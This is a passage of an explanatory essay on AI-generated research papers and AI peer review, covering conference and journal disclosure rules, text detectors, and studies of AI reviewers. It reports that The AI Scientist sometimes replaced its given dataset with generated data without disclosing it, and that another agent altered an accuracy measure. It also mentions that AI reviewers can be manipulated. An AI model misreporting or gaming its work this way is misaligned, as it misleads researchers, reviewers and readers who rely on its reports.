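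Even careful reviewers would accept more bad papers if the share of bad submissions rose. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 submissions were good, and reviewers with the human error rates accepted 263 papers, 55% of which were good. If 1,000 automated papers were added, 50 of them good, reviewers with the same error rates would accept another 24 good papers and 162 bad ones, and the share of accepted papers that were good would fall to 37%. If the extra work also made reviewers careless enough to accept 30% of bad papers instead of 17%, that share would fall to 25%.

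The numbers of good papers are assumptions, and the result would be milder if reviewers found bad automated papers easier to recognise than bad human ones. Some are easy to recognise, like the pest-detection paper that the workshop rejected. In those that pass review, the faults are more likely to be in the code. Other researchers may then cite or build on these papers, and so may automated systems, which often read only the abstract.

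## Rules, disclosure and machine reviewing as remedies

The AI Scientist's team put little strain on reviewers because it submitted only three papers, a number Sakana AI agreed on with the workshop's organisers to avoid overburdening them. Other users of such systems have made no such agreement, so conferences and journals have begun to write rules for AI-written papers, and some have tried AI reviewers to cope with the volume.

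### Sakana's precautions and the public code

Yamada and colleagues agreed in advance with the organisers to withdraw their three papers, and kept them off OpenReview's public forum, where ICLR posts submissions and reviews. They also got approval from UBC's institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research involving people, in this case the reviewers who gave their time to papers that nobody intended to publish.

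These precautions worked for the experiment they were designed for. The reviewers knew they might be reading AI-generated papers, and no faulty paper entered the literature. But the team's promises of consent and withdrawal covered only its own papers, and anyone can now download the code for both versions, which Sakana AI links to from its announcement of the *Nature* article.

Labelling is the only precaution that applies to other users. Hoangyell notes that the template-free version has its own licence, the "AI Scientist Source Code License". According to Skila AI, a site that lists software projects, any paper made with the code must disclose that AI created it, and the project supplies the wording.

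But a user can easily delete that statement, and Sakana AI could object only if it learned that the paper came from its code. The licence also covers only this code, not FARS or a system built from scratch, which a competent programmer with access to a good language model could write.

Sakana AI has called for shared norms on when and how to declare that a paper is AI-generated. It also noted that reviewers who see such a label may judge the science less fairly. The workshop dealt with this reasonably by letting its organisers know that three of the papers were AI-generated, while reviewers knew only that some might be. This approach works only if authors are willing to tell the organisers that they used AI to generate a paper.

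### What conferences and journals require

Yanan Sui told Scientific American that ICLR's main conference has strict rules that "do not allow submission of purely AI-written papers". The rules ICLR published for its 2026 conference are less strict. They require disclosure of any use of a large language model and hold authors and reviewers "ultimately responsible for their contributions". For the extreme case in which a model produces an entire piece of research, the organisers wrote that "we still require a human author for accountability".

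Read literally, this lets someone submit a paper by The AI Scientist under their own name if they disclose how they made it and accept responsibility for its contents. Sui may have meant only that every submitted paper must have a human author. The difference matters because people who want more publications will be willing to put their names on such papers.

ICLR's rules for 2027 are more detailed. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to have a section on AI use. Authors must disclose using AI for tasks that include proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods, interpreting results and generating synthetic datasets. ICLR only recommends disclosing AI use for drafting parts of the paper. These priorities are sensible because the worst faults in The AI Scientist's papers came from its experiments, not its prose.

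But authors can disclose only what they know. In tests by Luo and colleagues, The AI Scientist sometimes replaced the dataset it was given with one it had generated, and its papers did not always mention this. A user who relied on such a paper would unknowingly sign a false statement about synthetic data.

*Nature* does not accept language models as authors and requires researchers to be open about how they used them. In a March 2026 editorial, extracted on the website Information for Practice, the journal also encourages researchers to submit transcripts of prompts and responses when a model contributed to the creative part of a study, "as one would with data sets". For a system that runs dozens of experiments, these transcripts would serve much the same purpose as the execution logs that Luo and colleagues want journals to audit. However, because submission is voluntary, researchers with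 the most to hide are the least likely to provide them.

Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a paper, but it doesn't reduce the number of papers, so some organisers also limit submissions. ICLR's submission policies for 2027 limit each author to 20 papers, mainly to stop people from "spamming" the conference with "slop papers". They also limit submissions from a group of newcomers whose papers are much less likely than average to be accepted, though the organisers acknowledge that many papers from this group were excellent.

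Under the 20-paper limit, an author could still submit 20 automated papers for about $2,800 and take up about 240 hours of reviewers' time. A tighter limit would save more time but would also restrict the heads of large laboratories, who put their names to many papers by students. Caps also do little to slow growth in submissions when most of it comes from more people submitting one or two papers each, and arXiv's submissions kept rising after it introduced a cap.

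### Detecting undisclosed use

Any ban on AI-written papers depends on recognising them, and Sui admits that journals and conferences usually lack the tools to do so reliably. Even a small error rate could lead to many false accusations. If people wrote all of a conference's 20,000 submissions, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would mislabel 200 papers as AI-written.

ICLR and NeurIPS have used detectors of AI-written text in different ways. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) announced that it would use detectors only to decide which papers its area chairs should examine. Because detectors can be wrong, it would reject a paper only if a chair found "concrete evidence", such as false claims or invented references. NeurIPS relied more heavily on a detector for its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view on an issue in the field. After checking the accuracy of Pangram's detection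 software, the organisers rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4% of the total. They asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123.

ICLR's approach is fairer to authors and targets faults that matter whoever wrote the paper, but it only works if somebody finds them. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the company GPTZero found more than 50 hallucinated claims in ICLR 2026 submissions that several human reviewers had missed. The NeurIPS approach is quicker, but a text detector assesses who wrote the sentences, which is only loosely related to who did the research. It might flag Contaldi's study of arXiv, which a language model drafted and a physicist checked, and pass a worthless automated paper that somebody had reworded by hand.

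Rules about AI in reviewing are just as hard to enforce. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers because 506 reciprocal reviewers had broken its rules on using language models. Reciprocal reviewers review other papers in return for having their own considered, so the conference could punish them by rejecting their submissions.

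More than half of the researchers in a survey that Verma cites reported using AI tools while reviewing papers, so a complete ban would have to change a common habit. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help for 2027, but anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review must also submit the assessment they wrote themselves. The organisers say they are "much more interested in your unedited thoughts".

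### A separate conference for AI papers

Agents4Science 2025, a conference run by Stanford, invited AI-written papers. AI systems did most of the reviewing, with three of them reviewing every submission alongside some human reviewers. The organisers put all 315 papers and their reviews on OpenReview.

A conference for AI-written papers takes no time from the reviewers of other conferences, and its readers know that AI wrote the papers. It also gives researchers a public collection of such papers to study, including weak ones. The AI Scientist's team, by contrast, chose which three papers to send to ICBINB.

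The reviews were less useful as a guide to quality, because the three AI reviewers often disagreed sharply about the same paper, according to the blog post *Can AI replace human paper reviewers*. The post's analysis is rough, since its author used separate AI programs to collect the data, analyse it and make the slides. Still, a paper's acceptance means little if it depends on which model the organisers trust.

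There are two other objections to relying on separate venues. First, they attract only people who are open about using AI. Someone padding a CV would gain little from a conference for AI-written papers and would submit to an ordinary one instead. Second, separation removes the comparison with human work. The ICBINB result was informative, despite its weaknesses, because the same reviewers scored AI and human papers without knowing which were which.

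### An AI review for every AAAI paper

Organisers can also use AI to review papers produced with AI. AAAI tried AI reviewing on a large scale for its 2026 conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. OpenAI donated the computing.

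The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews contained no scores or recommendation to accept or reject.

Authors and committee members rated reviews on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. On average, AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. They did worse on the other three, as respondents thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors and give unhelpful suggestions.

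About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

The survey was voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Each response concerned one review, and only 2,009 of the 5,834 responses were about AI reviews, so the survey covered at most 9% of the AI reviews. It also measured people's opinions of the reviews rather than the reviews' accuracy, and a long, confident list of technical objections can impress a reader who does not check them.

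The pilot is good evidence that a conference can cheaply add an AI review to every paper and that many people will welcome it. The pilot did not test whether AI can relieve the shortage of reviewers, because AAAI did not replace any human reviewers. If anything, the committee had more to read, and some respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long.

### AI reviews against well-paid human ones

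Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University make a much bolder claim in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). They compared AI reviews with those from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. Former journal editors told King and Worthington that these reviews were among the best they had seen.

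The comparison covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. The first time it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and the second time it had instructions written for it and access to the web. A model from another company, GPT-5.5, then compared the AI and human reviews. Former editors of major journals, who did not know which reviews were by the AI, judged a sample.

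The AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. An AI judge may favor AI prose, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the claims in each review against the paper. Those checks and the editors' verdicts make it hard to dismiss the result as bias by the AI judge.

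The result is narrower than the title suggests, however. rapidPeer asks its reviewers for constructive advice and tells them not to concentrate on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. The study therefore shows that AI can give authors better advice than good human reviewers. It does not test whether AI can decide which papers deserve publication, the decision that large numbers of automated papers make harder. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the advice improved the papers, or what would happen if journals in general switched to AI reviewers.

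*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found more mixed results. In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. The two studies may differ on accuracy partly because King and Worthington tested a stronger set-up than most journals use and compared it with typical reviews from their service, while this study compared AI with the top-rated human. Both results favour using AI to comment on papers, as long as someone can remove its mistakes.

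### Unstable scores and shared mistakes

AI reviewers are weaker at scoring papers than at commenting on them. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. According to Voss, even the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. For two other OpenAI models, the figure was in the low 30s.

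Voss considers this a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, but ten identical scores in a row is a very strict test. If every paper were equally easy to score, a model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would pass the test on about 56.5% of them (0.945^10). The scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment showed that human reviewing is far less repeatable. Still, a one-point change can decide whether a paper near the threshold is accepted, and an author who knew this could resubmit until the score went up.

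The choice of model makes a much larger difference than repetition. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. Four of them rated between 80% and 99% of the papers as a weak accept or better, while the other two gave that rating to between 7% and 17%. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions. The models also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66, so an organiser who accepted only the highest-scoring papers could correct for a model's generosity, but the selection would still depend on the model.

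Small changes in the instructions also affect the models' reviews. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) gave four models 200 articles that leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, had already published. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews, ranging from 17.5% for the most lenient model to 100% for the harshest. Journals initially ask for major revisions to most papers, so the models may have treated the articles as new submissions. A commentary that Torres summarises supports this explanation. Adding one sentence saying that an article had already been revised raised the models' acceptance rate from 4% to 18%, and one model's from 15.5% to 68.5%.

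Combining reviews from several models only partly averages out their errors, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels of up to eight models on 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as human reviewers agreed with each other. But a panel of eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

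Adding more models would not help much. Eight equally good reviewers whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth 8 ÷ (1 + 7ρ) independent ones. If the panel is worth 2.4 to 3.0 independent reviewers, ρ is between about 0.24 and 0.33. At that level, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1 ÷ ρ, or about three to four reviewers. This estimate is rough because it treats human reviewers' errors as independent, which is not quite true.

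Models can therefore differ greatly in harshness and still miss the same weaknesses. Even when Mueller pooled all eight models' comments, they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. None of six remedies, such as choosing more varied models or discouraging conformity, both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reaches a similar conclusion from ICLR 2026 reviews and calls the excessive agreement a "hivemind effect".

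Shared blind spots may be worse when AI also wrote the paper. If a model designs an experiment that uses only a small artificial task to support a general claim, a reviewing model trained on much the same text may accept that evidence as sufficient. These studies used mostly or entirely human-written papers, so they do not show how large this effect would be.

### Finding errors

In *Beyond Imitation*, Clanuwat (2026) argues that AI reviewers should concentrate on finding errors, which takes human reviewers a lot of time, instead of imitating human reviews. A person can check an alleged error, which is an advantage over scoring. Hamroun planted one flaw in each of the published articles, and the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

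In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test. They inserted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors changed a number or an equation, some misrepresented a cited source and others created a contradiction, for example between the abstract and the results. The table gives the percentage of errors that five of the twelve systems tested found in the astrophysics papers.

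| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence instruction | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |

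Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical themselves. It did best on citations because it always retrieves and reads the cited papers, while the other systems could skip this step or had no means to do it. Claude Code found the most numerical errors, by writing small programs to check the numbers. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1% of the errors and Skepthical found 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most systems raised few false alarms.

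Machine reviewing could catch many mistakes if a conference chose its system carefully, but a poorly chosen chatbot given a one-sentence prompt would miss nearly all of them. The benchmark did not include human reviewers for comparison. Busy reviewers would probably also overlook many of the subtler errors, so a detection rate of 70% or 80% may well improve on present practice.

But these errors were all visible in the papers. An AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript would still miss faults in the code, such as the overlap in the accepted workshop paper. AI reviewers can also be manipulated, so a conference that relied on them alone would give dishonest authors a new way to get poor papers accepted.

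### Who answers for an AI-written paper

Among the researchers who report the best results for AI reviewers, Biswas and colleagues present AI reviews as a complement to human ones, while King and Worthington discuss replacing human reviewers as a serious option for journals. Both approaches leave open who is responsible when a bad paper passes review.

In the commentary that Torres summarises, Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim argue that reviewers must be accountable for the experiments they request, and that a language model cannot be. An additional experiment can take an author months. An editor can ask a human reviewer to justify the request, and can stop inviting a reviewer who makes unreasonable demands. A model can also produce a justification when asked, but it faces no consequences if the justification is wrong.

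ICML could punish reviewers who broke its rules because they had papers of their own to lose. Journals can also hold human authors responsible. If a journal finds that a paper is false, it can ask the author for the data, retract the paper and inform the author's university. None of this would affect The AI Scientist, so both ICLR and *Nature* require human authors.

Maria Liakata goes further and wants people to take part in the research itself. She told Scientific American that she expects "advanced human-agent interaction where the human can scrutinize and contribute to the process", not fully autonomous discovery. Clune expects people to eventually become curators of AI's discoveries. The two roles could involve similar work for some time, since curators also need to be able to tell sound results from faulty ones.

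Liakata's view fits the evidence on current systems well. People found the invented datasets in Luo and colleagues' study, the altered measure of accuracy in the Agentic Scientist's project and the overlap in the workshop paper's test set. But an expert may need a day or more to read the code behind a $140 paper, and someone who does this for every paper can no longer produce 100 of them.

That work would fall on the author, who gains from the paper, instead of on unpaid reviewers. But a signature alone does not prove that anyone has done the work. ICLR's rules for 2027 come closer to requiring it. Their sample disclosure, which authors can adapt, includes the statement "LLM-generated code was verified and tested for correctness by 2 authors". To sign that honestly for the workshop paper, two people would have had to check its code, where they could have found the overlap before any reviewer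 saw the paper.
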